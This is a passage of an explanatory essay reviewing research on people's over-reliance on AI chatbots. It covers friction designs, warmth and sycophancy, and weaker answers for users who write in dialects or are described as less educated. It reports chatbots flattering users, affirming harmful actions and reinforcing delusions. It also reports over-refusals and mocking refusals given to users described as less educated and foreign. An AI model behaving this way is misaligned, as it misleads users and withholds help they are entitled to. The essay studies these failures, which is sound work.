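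Accuracy over all questions barely changed because forcing seems to have made participants benefit less from good advice. The figures in the table imply that, on questions the AI got right, participants were correct about 72% of the time when they saw its suggestion immediately and about 67% of the time with forcing. If those rates held elsewhere, forcing would increase the number of correct decisions only when the AI was wrong more than about a fifth of the time. This is a rough estimate from rounded averages, but it suggests that using forcing on every answer becomes harder to justify as systems improve, unless the stakes are high.

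Users also rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, against 2.64). They trusted and liked them slightly less on average, though these differences were not statistically significant. Across individual designs, Buçinca and colleagues found that people coped best with the AI's mistakes when using the designs they trusted and preferred least. A company that chooses its interface by asking users what they like could therefore choose one that leaves them more exposed to errors.

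### Who gains from having to think

Forcing people to think may help those who enjoy thinking more than it helps those who don't. Psychologists call this enjoyment "need for cognition" and measure it with questions such as whether someone prefers complex problems to simple ones. Buçinca and colleagues split their participants at the median score and looked at the questions the AI got wrong. Among people with a high need for cognition, fully correct decisions rose from 2% to 11% when the design made them think first. Among the others, they rose from 3% to about 6%, which was not a statistically significant improvement. A design that helps the average user could therefore widen the gap between the two groups.

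The evidence for this inequality is weaker than it first appears. On the simpler job of picking the ingredient, people with high and low need for cognition both improved significantly and by similar amounts (from 8% to 29% correct and from 9% to 26%, respectively). Buçinca and colleagues tested each group separately, which cannot establish that one gained more than the other. People with a high need for cognition also had more room to reduce their over-reliance. When they saw suggestions immediately, they followed 77% of the wrong ones, compared with 50% for the others, who more often made mistakes of their own.

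Shaw and Nave found a related pattern across their experiments with a chatbot. Accuracy depended less on whether the chatbot was right for people with a high need for cognition and for people who scored well on a short reasoning test. People who trusted AI more depended on it more.

In the meal experiment, people with a high need for cognition, who enjoy effortful thinking, trusted and preferred the forcing designs significantly less than the simple ones, while the others rated both about equally. Buçinca and colleagues therefore suggest that stricter designs might suit people who are less inclined to think hard, since these people may benefit from the designs and seem willing to accept them. They did not test this, and a product would need a way to identify these users.

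### When checking is cheap

Forcing is based on the assumption that people won't examine an answer unless something makes them. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue instead that people choose, often without noticing, between accepting the AI's answer, checking it, and doing the task themselves. They weigh the effort each option takes against its likely benefit, and over-rely on the AI when checking and doing the task both take too much effort for what they would gain. An explanation that is as hard to check as the original task, as explanations often were in the earlier experiments, gives people no reason to change strategy.

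The researchers tested this in five maze studies with 731 participants. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI system suggested the right one 80% of the time. In some versions, it also drew its route on the maze. When its suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall, so participants could find the mistake by following the route.

The drawn route reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, which had 50 rows and 50 columns, because following a line was much less work than solving the maze. It did not measurably reduce over-reliance in small and medium-sized mazes. Participants who got the same route as written directions ("left, up, right") over-relied more than those who saw it drawn, and about as much as those who got no explanation. In a small exploratory test, the route turned blue from the point where it broke through a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted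 a wrong suggestion.

Participants also over-relied less when a correct answer was worth more to them, at 50 cents per maze rather than one cent. With an AI that is wrong 20% of the time, accepting every suggestion loses an average of 10 cents per maze at the higher rate and a fifth of a cent at the lower one. It makes sense that people checked less at the lower rate, since few would search a large maze to save so little.

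This account makes the results on cognitive surrender look less alarming. Participants with nothing to gain accepted most of the chatbot's answers, and those with money at stake accepted fewer of the wrong ones, as Vasconcelos and colleagues would predict. The account also connects the case for friction to the case for transparency. A forced wait makes accepting an answer less convenient, while a drawn route makes the answer easier to check and requires less effort from the user.

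Making answers easy to check is harder with language models. A route drawn on a maze is easy to check because any error is visible, but a chatbot's paragraph supporting a false claim may contain nothing visibly wrong. The closest equivalents are a quotation next to the claim it supports, or a test that shows whether code runs correctly. Even then, checking takes some people more effort than others, for instance if the source is not in their first language.

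### Friction in writing with a chatbot

Writing tasks seldom have a single right answer, so researchers who study writing with a chatbot ask how much of the thinking the writer still does. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, built six versions of a chatbot based on GPT-4o, each with a different obstacle. Their 24 participants wrote texts of 50 to 80 words on general topics such as nuclear power, with each of the six versions, with an ordinary chatbot and without a chatbot. After each text, they rated how strongly they felt it was their own.

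| Version | What it changed | Feeling of ownership (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | Participants wrote alone | 4.71 |
| Elenchus | The chatbot only asked questions | 4.25 |
| Think Multiplier | Requests needed at least 20 words, and replies were at most about half as long as the request | 3.92 |
| Less is More | Each reply was one sentence long | 3.38 |
| Timer Lockout | The reply vanished after 15 seconds unless the user revealed it again | 3.21 |
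| User Echo | Users drafted their own answer before the chatbot replied | 3.04 |
| Hold Reveal | Users could read the reply only while holding down four keys | 3.00 |
| Ordinary chatbot | Nothing | 2.00 |

All six obstacles increased people's sense of ownership, and all but User Echo also helped them remember what they had written. On a scale from 0 to 1, recall averaged 0.38 with the ordinary chatbot, about 0.78 with Elenchus and 0.88 when people wrote alone. The study had only 24 participants, so the exact ranking of the designs is uncertain, but those that withheld finished prose tended to do best.

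The result for User Echo matters because User Echo is the closest to the answer-first design. Participants contributed their own ideas, but the chatbot could then turn those ideas into ready-to-use text. Chen and Gero suggest that one early moment of effort may not keep people involved afterwards. Answering first covers most of a decision between two options but only the beginning of a writing task.

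The obstacles took a lot of time. Participants took an average of 3.15 minutes with the ordinary chatbot and about twice as long with Think Multiplier. Every version with an obstacle also took longer on average than writing without a chatbot, which produced the strongest sense of ownership and the best recall. Chen and Gero measured effort, time, ownership and memory but not the quality of the writing, so the extra time may have produced better texts. Without evidence of that, someone who wants to remember a short paragraph and feel that it is their own would do better to write it without the chatbot.

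Whether an obstacle helped depended on what the writer needed. One participant found Elenchus's questions useful for deciding what to think about. Another already had an argument and wanted supporting facts, but got more questions. With Timer Lockout and Hold Reveal, some participants concentrated on keeping the text in view instead of on their ideas. These obstacles make the answer harder to reach without making the user think about it. The "implicit answer" is a design closer to Elenchus, which gives reasoning but leaves users to draw the conclusion.

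A gentler approach is to show people what they are doing and leave the choice to them. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, first asked 47 people to write about a short story by O. Henry, with AI suggestions for at least one of two tasks. The researchers compared each text with the AI's suggestion, including texts by people who had not seen it, because texts about the same story overlap to some extent anyway. People who saw a complete suggested answer wrote texts closer to it in wording and sentiment. The suggestions contained no deliberate errors, so this is evidence that they influenced people, but not that people relied on them too much.

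Welzel and Vincent built a writing interface that displays, as the user types, how similar the text is to the AI's suggestions. Writers can still use any suggestion, but the display gives them a reason to consider whether they meant to borrow so much. In a trial where students thought aloud as they wrote, the display seemed to make them more aware of what they were reusing. Only four students took part, so the trial shows that the idea is worth testing but not that the display changes how people write.

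### Workarounds and high-stakes moments

The main objection to friction is that people can avoid it, as some of Chen and Gero's participants did within minutes. One added strings of repeated letters to requests to reach the 20 words that Think Multiplier required, and another pasted in the chatbot's earlier replies. A third said of Timer Lockout, "I just wrote it myself". Writing without help may be a good outcome in a writing lesson, but it is a poor one for someone who needed help.

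Users can also switch to another tool. Welzel and Vincent excluded seven of their 54 recruits for apparently using outside AI tools, despite instructions not to. A company that slows down its chatbot has to compete with companies that don't, some of which sell tools that make decisions for the user. Constantin (2026), in *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'*, describes an app called Moot, in which five AI personas debate a user's life choices and vote on them.

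Advocates of friction reply that it doesn't have to apply to every answer. A 30-second wait on each of a hundred questions would add 50 minutes, but limiting it to the ten most important would add only five. Buçinca and colleagues proposed reserving the strongest cognitive forcing for the small share of decisions it would substantially improve. They suggested using the AI's uncertainty and the user's need for cognition to predict which decisions those would be.

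This reply answers much of the objection, but it leaves the difficulty of choosing when to add friction. A system that could reliably predict its own errors could correct them or decline to answer, so it would need friction less. Stakes are easier to recognise than errors, because software can detect that a user is about to send money or delete files, and can often detect that a question concerns the dose of a medicine, without determining whether the answer is right. Friction at those points would also waste less of the user's time on trivial questions, and people may accept it more readily when they can see what they stand to lose.

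Another option is to let users choose when to have friction. Chen and Gero's participants often wanted a chatbot that could switch between asking questions and giving direct help. OpenAI introduced something similar in July 2025 with ChatGPT's study mode, which guides users through a problem step by step. A student who chooses this mode has little reason to get around it. But an optional mode doesn't help users who accept a wrong answer without suspecting that it needed any thought, and those are the users advocates of friction wanted the design to help.

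## The case for changing how the model talks to users

Changing the model would help even the users who never suspect a wrong answer, because they wouldn't have to do anything. People judge an adviser partly by manner, and developers choose a chatbot's manner when they train the model and when they write its system prompt, the instructions that users don't see. Advocates of changing the model therefore hold developers responsible for the misplaced trust that a friendly or flattering manner creates. They want developers to correct the manner once, instead of asking hundreds of millions of people to allow for it in every conversation.

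Differences between products suggest that developers have a choice. 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* describes a test in which researchers posed as a user with signs of psychosis in conversations with several chatbots. Grok and Gemini encouraged the delusions, while a newer ChatGPT model and Claude were more cautious. Futurism reported that Luke Nicholls, a psychology doctoral student who worked on the test, called such reinforcement "a preventable alignment failure". Stanford University (2026) described 19 real conversations in which chatbots amplified users' distorted beliefs. When Stanford researchers replayed harmful conversations to a range of models, newer and larger ones did not behave consistently better, so the problem does not seem to disappear as models improve.

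Users may also be unable to fully protect themselves from sycophancy. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulated users who adjust their beliefs exactly as much as the evidence warrants. A sycophantic chatbot could still make them increasingly sure of something false. This happened even when the chatbot could not invent facts, because it could mislead them by choosing which true facts to mention. Telling users about the sycophancy made false confidence rarer but did not eliminate it, even when the chatbot was also truthful. A simulation cannot show how often real users would be misled, but this one suggests that teaching people about sycophancy is not a complete remedy.

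### Training models to be warmer

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, *Nature*, 2026) tested whether a friendlier manner makes a model less accurate. It defines warmth as the degree to which a model's output leads users to infer good intent.

The researchers started with 1,617 conversations that ChatGPT users had donated, containing 3,667 replies. They asked GPT-4o to rewrite each reply with more warmth, empathy, informality and validation while keeping the meaning and facts the same. They then trained five models from 2024 on the rewritten replies: GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama, a Mistral model and a Qwen model. Human raters confirmed that the retrained models sounded warmer.

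Each model answered questions in its own words before and after the training. The tests had 500 questions each on trivia, common misconceptions and medicine, and 125 on whether the model would promote conspiracy theories. The warm models' error rates were higher by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The original error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, and the average rise was 7.43 points. The paper's abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, which is well above these averages.

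The researchers also added sentences to the questions to imitate what people reveal in conversation, such as a mood or a mistaken belief ("I think the answer is London").

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and deference to the model | 5.2 |
| The question and sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a false belief | 11.0 |
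| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

When users expressed sadness, the gap in errors between the warm and original models widened by 60%, while anger and happiness made no significant difference. In the paper's example, a user feels down and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the mistake, whereas the warm one sympathises and agrees. The warm models also made more errors when users expressed no belief, so agreement with users explains only part of the gap.

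Any retraining can damage a model, so the researchers checked whether warmth caused the extra errors. They trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The warm models' replies were shorter than the originals' (734 characters on average, against 877), but adjusting for length only reduced the average rise in errors to 6.99 points. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. Except for the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on a knowledge test, they also did about as well on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed most of the problem.

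Asking for warmth in the system prompt, without retraining, had similar but smaller and less consistent effects. This matters because writing a system prompt is much easier than training a model.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models learn the trade-off between warmth and accuracy from people, who often soften the truth or tell white lies to preserve a relationship. Models may also learn it from the human ratings used in training, if raters reward warmth over correctness. The results don't show that every way of making a model warm makes it less accurate. Large companies may use more sophisticated training, and messages that combine sadness, a false belief and a factual question may be rare. The study also didn't involve users, so it didn't measure how many people would accept the warm models' worse answers.

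### When a model takes the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked beyond factual questions and studied how social sycophancy affects users. This is their term for a model affirming the user's actions or self-image. A model can do this while contradicting what the user literally says. For example, it may tell someone who writes "I think I did something wrong" that they did what was right for them.

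The researchers first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, endorsed what users had done or proposed to do. People endorsed the user's actions in 39% of 3,027 requests for everyday advice, and the models did so far more often. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 Reddit posts in which someone asked whether they were in the wrong and the community decided that they were. The models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases. They also endorsed 47% of the actions described in 6,560 statements about harmful behaviour, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

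Cheng and colleagues summarise this as models affirming users 49% more often than people did. The figure appears to be an average gap in percentage points, since the human rate for the Reddit posts was zero by design and a percentage increase from zero can't be calculated. The community's verdict is also a judgement rather than an established fact, although the researchers got similar results when they used other people's judgements.

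Three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States then tested the effect of this affirmation. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. One also varied the tone of the reply, and the other varied whether participants thought an AI or a person had written it. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. Participants in all three experiments then rated how strongly they felt they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising.

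| Effect of the sycophantic reply (on a 7-point scale) | Imagined dilemma, tone varied | Imagined dilemma, author varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

People also preferred the model that had this effect on them. In the live chats and the experiment on tone, participants rated sycophantic replies as better and trusted the sycophantic model more, by 6% to 9% depending on the measure. They were 13% more willing to use it again. Some described it as "objective" or "fair" when it had only echoed their own view.

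The live chat was the most realistic of the three experiments and showed the smallest effects, though they were still clear. Its results are also the hardest to interpret as errors of judgement, because the researchers heard only one side of each conflict. Some participants may well have been in the right, and a critical chatbot would have misled those participants. None of the experiments included a neutral reply for comparison, because participants tended to read attempts at neutrality as approval. The figures therefore show the difference in effect between praise and criticism, but not how much each contributed to it.

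### Why a neutral tone or an AI label did not help

Giving the sycophantic replies a more machine-like tone did not measurably change how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, so warmth does not seem to be the whole problem. People seem to have been influenced by the verdict, which was the same in both tones. Sycophantic replies were also less likely to consider the other person's point of view, and a flatter tone does not correct that omission.

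Telling participants that an AI had written the reply did not protect them either. They trusted the supposed AI less than the supposed human and rated its replies as worse, but its replies affected their judgement about as much, so lower trust again did not mean much less influence. Labelling a reply as AI-written does not show whether it is one-sided, and someone who has just heard that they were right has little reason to look for another opinion.

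These results are compatible with the *Nature* study, in which warmth did a lot of damage, because the two studies changed different things. Cheng and colleagues changed the tone of a reply and kept its verdict fixed, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues trained models on warm replies and let them write new ones. Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether he was wrong to read his partner's messages, and it tells him that he was only protecting himself. Removing the emojis and sympathy from that reply leaves its verdict in place, but training the model on thousands of sympathetic replies can change the verdict it gives the next person who asks.

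A developer who wants less sycophancy should therefore work on what the model concludes, and cannot expect a colder tone to solve the problem. Training models to sound colder left two of the three about as accurate as before and improved the third slightly, so it mostly avoided adding errors without removing existing ones.

### Conversational delivery and the decision to check

Tone can still affect readers directly on questions of fact. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which 477 participants thought they were helping to test a new health assistant. Each participant asked it one question and got false information, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. Participants who got a highly conversational reply found the information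 more credible than those who got a less conversational one.

Liao and Sundar also tested ways to check the reply. Some participants saw only a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, some had to click a verification button before they could continue, some could click it if they wanted to, and the rest had no such option. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button; the icon alone was not enough. Nearly half of the participants who could verify the information did so. Those who chose to click may have been more sceptical from the start, so the button may not fully explain their lower trust. Because every participant received false information, the experiment cannot show whether a less conversational chatbot would make people doubt true answers too.

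*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) included right answers as well. In the study, 199 people were given six difficult multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. A chatbot based on GPT-4.1 gave each person three right and three wrong answers. About half of the participants saw neutral answers. The others saw the same answers rewritten to open with "Amazing question!", include emojis and close with a friendly offer to continue. Participants could use any other source, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

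The chatbot's warmth roughly doubled the odds that participants would agree with a wrong answer. The researchers present this as an effect on over-reliance, but the estimated effect on right answers was almost as large (1.9 times the odds) and only just missed statistical significance. Warmth seems to have made people more likely to agree with the chatbot in general, without making them worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. It also did not significantly reduce participants' accuracy when the chatbot was wrong, perhaps because many who rejected its answer chose another wrong option. The contrast between the chatbots was modest, since participants rated even the neutral one 4.78 out of 7 for warmth, against 5.66 for the warm one.

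Warmth had no measurable effect on whether people checked the answers. That depended mostly on the person, with 82 participants visiting ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 never doing so. People who generally trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere. Consulting another AI tool made participants more accurate, but visiting ordinary websites did not, probably because the researchers had chosen questions for which search results are misleading. Making a model less warm would therefore do little to get people who never check to start, but the designs that make checking easier or harder to skip could still help.

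### Instructions that discourage agreement

The easiest way to change how a model talks to users is to add an instruction. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) gives two examples. The milder one is for the model to consider whether a user's claim is correct before agreeing with it. The stronger one is for it to treat such claims as hypotheses, and includes the sentence "Do not change your answer merely because the user pushes back."

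Telling a model not to be sycophantic can make it hedge on questions it would otherwise answer correctly. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) tested DeepSeek, Doubao and Qwen on questions that included a user's mistaken belief. In several settings, an instruction against sycophancy reduced the rate at which the belief turned a correct answer into a wrong one, by up to 6.5 percentage points. But when the models answered without a reasoning step, the instruction also replaced 21.8% of DeepSeek's correct answers and 20.9% of Doubao's with expressions of uncertainty, even though the models had given those answers despite the user's mistaken belief. Reasoning made this less common in all three models. A user who gets a hedge instead of a correct answer loses some useful help, much like a user whom a general warning has made too sceptical.

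A more promising approach is to have the model rephrase a user's statement as a question before answering. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine, along with statements of the same content that ranged from plain assertions to firm convictions. Models were more sycophantic towards statements than questions, and the user's degree of certainty also affected sycophancy. Having the model rephrase statements as questions reduced sycophancy more than telling it not to be sycophantic. Developers can build this step into a product, so users don't have to learn to phrase their messages neutrally.

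Long conversations are harder to fix. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) modelled delusional conversations and found that the strongest influence sustaining the delusion was the chatbot's consistency with its own earlier replies. Its tendency to mirror the user, which is what people usually mean by sycophancy, had a weaker effect. A model that has agreed ten times that a neighbour is sending coded messages may agree again because it agreed before. Developers who test only single replies would miss this. Features that adapt a chatbot to its user may add to the difficulty, since they can make models more agreeable, according to MIT's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*.

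Companies also have a commercial reason not to reduce sycophancy, because people preferred the sycophantic model. OpenAI did withdraw an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it was too sycophantic, but Cheng and colleagues doubt that market forces will usually be enough. They propose that regulators require developers to measure sycophancy before releasing a model.

### Doing without the chatbot

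Some critics think the main problem is the chatbot format itself, so changing how a chatbot talks won't fix it. Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026), in *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?*, argue that the format encourages misplaced trust. A spreadsheet shows the formulas behind its results, but a chatbot gives a single finished answer that hides the choice of what to include, so users have to find out for themselves what is missing. People also treat a chatbot as a cooperative conversation partner, even when they know it is a machine, so they seldom think to contest what it tells them.

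Asking a different chatbot may not provide much variety. The paper cites research in which models from several companies were asked for a metaphor about time, and all of them gave one of the same two answers. The alternatives the paper suggests include systems that present several perspectives and tools made for a single task, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Users could also learn more easily where a single-task tool fails.

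The argument against conversational interfaces in particular is weaker. Several of the harms in the paper, including deepfakes, job losses and energy use, could continue if people used the same models through menus and buttons. A narrow tool also helps only people who know it exists and how to use it. The paper relies on other people's research and includes no experiment comparing a chatbot with the proposed alternatives.

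*Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) develops one of these alternatives, an interface that would show several personas at once, each with its own perspective or expertise, so that users have to compare their answers. The idea comes partly from multiplayer games, in which players with different roles solve problems together. The interface could help someone decide whether to move abroad, since reasonable people could weigh the considerations differently. It would probably help less with facts, because the same model would typically write every persona's answer. All of the personas could get the date of a treaty wrong, and their agreement would make the mistake more convincing. The proposal is still untested, and the paper calls for studies with users.

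The evidence for replacing chat in some tasks is stronger than the evidence for abandoning it entirely. *Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (2025) describes a system in which a model responds to a request by building an interactive page instead of writing a reply. These pages had clear advantages for structured tasks with a lot of information, but ordinary conversation remained competitive for other tasks. Building a page could take several minutes, which is too long for a quick question.

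### The case for keeping warmth and conversation

Conversation makes information easier to reach. Yazan and colleagues describe a study in which people completed 24 tasks with both Bing Chat and Bing's ordinary search engine. They did equally well with each, but the chatbot took less time and fewer clicks, and they found it more satisfying. The reduced effort may matter most to people who struggle to choose search terms or read long pages. Developers could try to widen access further by having a model speak in a user's sociolect, the way of speaking associated with their social group, though this raises other problems.

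Conversation can also lead people away from false beliefs. In a 2024 experiment, more than 2,100 people described a conspiracy theory they found convincing to a chatbot based on GPT-4, which responded to the evidence they gave. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, according to Axios' *Chatbots can chip away at belief in conspiracy theories* (2024). *AI Might Actually Change Minds About Conspiracy Theories* reports that the effect lasted for at least two months and that the personalised replies made participants feel heard. The chatbot disagreed with people, and conversation let it address each person's own reasons, which a plain list of facts could not have done. However, the experiment as reported doesn't show how much the friendly exchange contributed beyond the facts themselves.

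People in distress have the strongest claim to a warm reply, and the evidence suggests that a model can comfort them without confirming what they believe. It could, for example, tell a frightened man that his fear sounds exhausting without agreeing that his neighbours are watching him. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) counted a reply as unsafe if it offered emotional validation while confirming a delusion or enabling harm. Among validating replies from open-source models, 73% to 81% were unsafe in conversations with delusional users, compared with 28% to 38% in matched conversations with users who were distressed but not delusional. For two proprietary models, the share was below 5% in both kinds of conversation.

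Ibrahim and colleagues propose either training models on examples of this kind of "warm but honest" disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists, or rewarding warmth and accuracy together. They leave open whether either method would preserve both qualities. The low rates for the two proprietary models are a reason for optimism, but they also mean that a distressed person's safety currently depends on which chatbot they use.

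## The case for starting with the users who are served worst

The same chatbot can also be riskier for one user than for another. Advocates of starting with the worst-served users argue that people differ in the answers they get and in their means of checking them, so a design judged on the average user can preserve or widen these differences in risk. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) make a similar case for people whom a system affects indirectly, such as the patients of a doctor who uses it, in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*. They advise designers to ask early who has little say in the design and whom the system is most likely to harm, and to involve those people throughout.

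A simple formula shows where the differences can arise:

wrong answers acted on = answers received × share that are wrong × share of wrong answers the user doesn't catch

A group can be worse off because more of the answers it gets are wrong, because checking them is harder for its members, or because its members have had less chance to learn where chatbots fail.

### Users described as less educated or foreign

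In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested whether GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 8B answered the same question differently for different people. They put a short biography of the user before each of 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions and 1,000 about science. One biography described a Harvard-trained neuroscientist from Boston, another a Texan who "didn't get much schoolin'", and a third a Russian villager who wrote in simple English.

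All three models did significantly worse on the misconception questions when the biography described a less educated person or a non-native speaker than with no biography. But the biographies also differed in hobbies, jobs and style, so the researchers wrote pairs of biographies that differed only in education, one pair for an American and one for an Iranian.

| Correct answers to science questions | No biography | American, more educated | American, less educated | Iranian, more educated | Iranian, less educated |
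|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.2% | 95.4% | 96.2% | 96.0% | 95.4% |
| Claude Opus | 95.6% | 94.1% | 91.7% | 94.8% | 69.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 88.7% | 67.4% | 74.3% | 77.0% | 66.0% |

Claude Opus gave the less educated Iranian far fewer correct answers than anyone else, while GPT-4 was about equally accurate for all four people. Llama did badly with every biography, almost as badly for the educated American as for the less educated Iranian, so the extra text itself may have lowered its accuracy. The matched comparison is therefore strong evidence of unequal treatment by one model, but weaker evidence for the paper's broader conclusion that all three models underperform for these groups.

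Some of the answers from Claude that the researchers counted as not correct were refusals. Across the experiments, Claude refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users and 3.61% of questions without a biography. For example, it declined to tell the Russian villager which type of bomb releases much of its energy as heat, but answered "nuclear" when the same question came without a biography. Poole-Dayan and colleagues read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in 43.74% of those to less educated users. In one reply, Claude imitated broken English. Users can see a refusal, so it doesn't lead to over-reliance, but it deprives them of help that others get.

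The researchers suggest that the models may have learned prejudice from their training text, and that human raters may have rewarded answers that matched their own mistaken beliefs. They tested neither explanation.

People seldom describe themselves before asking a science question, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their invented biographies may exaggerate the effect by relying on stereotypes. The set-up is more realistic when a chatbot remembers personal details from earlier conversations, as ChatGPT can, but a stored note that someone repairs cars is a much weaker cue than a paragraph of dialect. The models tested are also several generations old, so the figures describe failures in 2024 and can't show how current products treat users.

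### Fluency and language in newer models

The closest recent tests changed the language of the request instead of describing the user. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) had a model translate real Chinese requests for writing help into English at different levels of fluency. They gave 5,000 of these prompts to 34 models that anyone can download, and another model scored the replies.

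Requests with weak organisation, limited vocabulary or thinly developed ideas led to replies with the same weaknesses, although the models copied few spelling or grammar mistakes. A one-point improvement in one aspect of fluency, on a four-point scale, raised the quality of the reply by 0.04 to 0.14 points out of five. If each one-point step has the same effect, moving from the bottom of the fluency scale to the top would add 0.12 to 0.42 points. The effect of any one aspect is modest, but people who struggle with English will often be weak in several.

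Part of the loss may have come from requests with undeveloped ideas, which give a model less information. The researchers also scored only the first reply, though a user could ask for a better one. They respond that having to spend the extra time and effort would itself be a disadvantage.

*Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) is more encouraging. It found no detectable overall difference in accuracy when GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered electrical and computer engineering questions in Persian and in English. The mathematical notation was the same in both languages, which probably helped. Even so, up to a fifth of the answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right when the language changed. Each model answered only once, so some of these changes may have been chance.

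A gap can also persist while everyone gets better answers. In *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash did about as well on law questions in German as the previous version had done in English. German speakers were getting much better answers than before, but they were still about one model generation behind English speakers.

### Testing a chatbot in several dialects

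The gap depends on the product and the task, so auditors have to measure it in the products people use. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) proposes a method that works without access to the company's code. Auditors collect questions that real users might ask, rewrite them in several dialects, give every version to the chatbot and compare the quality of the answers.

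Earlier audits often reused social media posts. In one collection that pairs tweets in African American English with "standard" versions, over 10% of the original tweets contain more swear words than their "standard" versions. A model might respond worse to those tweets because of the swearing rather than the dialect, so Harvey and colleagues recommend writing new questions that suit the chatbot's purpose.

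They tried the method on Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant. Their 720 prompts were versions of Amazon's published example questions, written in standard American English and five other dialects, with and without features such as typing errors. Rufus gave significantly more incorrect answers to prompts in African American, Indian and Singaporean English than to those in standard American English. Typing errors made the differences larger.

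Much of the trouble came from questions that left out the verb "to be", as speakers of African American and Singaporean English often do (e.g. "This jacket machine washable?"). Rufus answered 6 of 108 questions about a specific product incorrectly (6%) when the verb was included, but failed on 25 of 36 (69%) when it was omitted, searching for other products instead of answering.

If few customers leave out the verb, Amazon's assistant could have a high average score while failing most of the time for those who do. Amazon could correct the fault without knowing anyone's race or making the product worse for other customers. The harm is probably more lost time than false belief, because a shopper who asks about washing a jacket and gets links to other jackets can see that something has gone wrong.

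Software produced the dialect versions by applying grammatical rules, and some of the Chicano English prompts were identical to the originals. Real speakers may also write differently when they address a chatbot. Harvey and colleagues therefore treat the results as evidence of bias against text in a dialect rather than evidence about the people who speak it. They consider questions written by speakers the best test, but recruiting people costs more.

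### How a reward model can pass on a bias

A dialect bias can enter a chatbot during training. Developers often use human judgements about which of two answers is better to train a reward model, which scores answers. They then train the chatbot to write answers that score highly. If the scores are less reliable for prompts in one dialect, this training will more often reinforce worse answers for people who write in that dialect.

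Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, examined 17 reward models with 1,843 prompts, each paired with a preferred answer and a rejected one. They used software to convert the prompts and answers into African American English, which they call African American Language. A reward model was right when:

score of the preferred answer > score of the rejected answer

Average accuracy fell from about 78% on the original text to 74% on the converted text, a statistically significant drop for 12 of the 17 models. In one example, a user asks for the PIN of a partner's iPhone. The reward model correctly gave a refusal the higher score when the question was in mainstream English, but gave the higher score to an answer containing a number when the question was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

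The reward models also tended to score the mainstream version of a text above the converted one, and they gave higher scores to mainstream replies even when the prompt was in African American English. Training a chatbot on scores like these would lead it to answer in mainstream English however the user writes, though some speakers may prefer that.

The evidence that reward models generally score African American English lower is weaker than the evidence that they are less accurate on it. On 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, the results were mixed, and slightly more models favoured African American English than favoured mainstream English. Unnatural phrasing from the conversion software may therefore explain some of the low scores, although the human texts were mostly social media posts without prompts, which reward models don't normally score. Accuracy was measured only on the converted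 text.

Mire and colleagues did not train a chatbot with these scores, so they could not measure how much of the bias would reach users. That would depend partly on the training prompts. If few are in African American English, errors in scoring them will do little damage, but the chatbot will also get little training in answering them.

### When checking costs more

Blind people use apps such as Be My AI to describe photographs, labels and documents. If an app reads an 8 mg dose as 6 mg, a sighted person can find the mistake by looking at the bottle, but a blind person may have to take another photograph, try a different app or ask someone for help.

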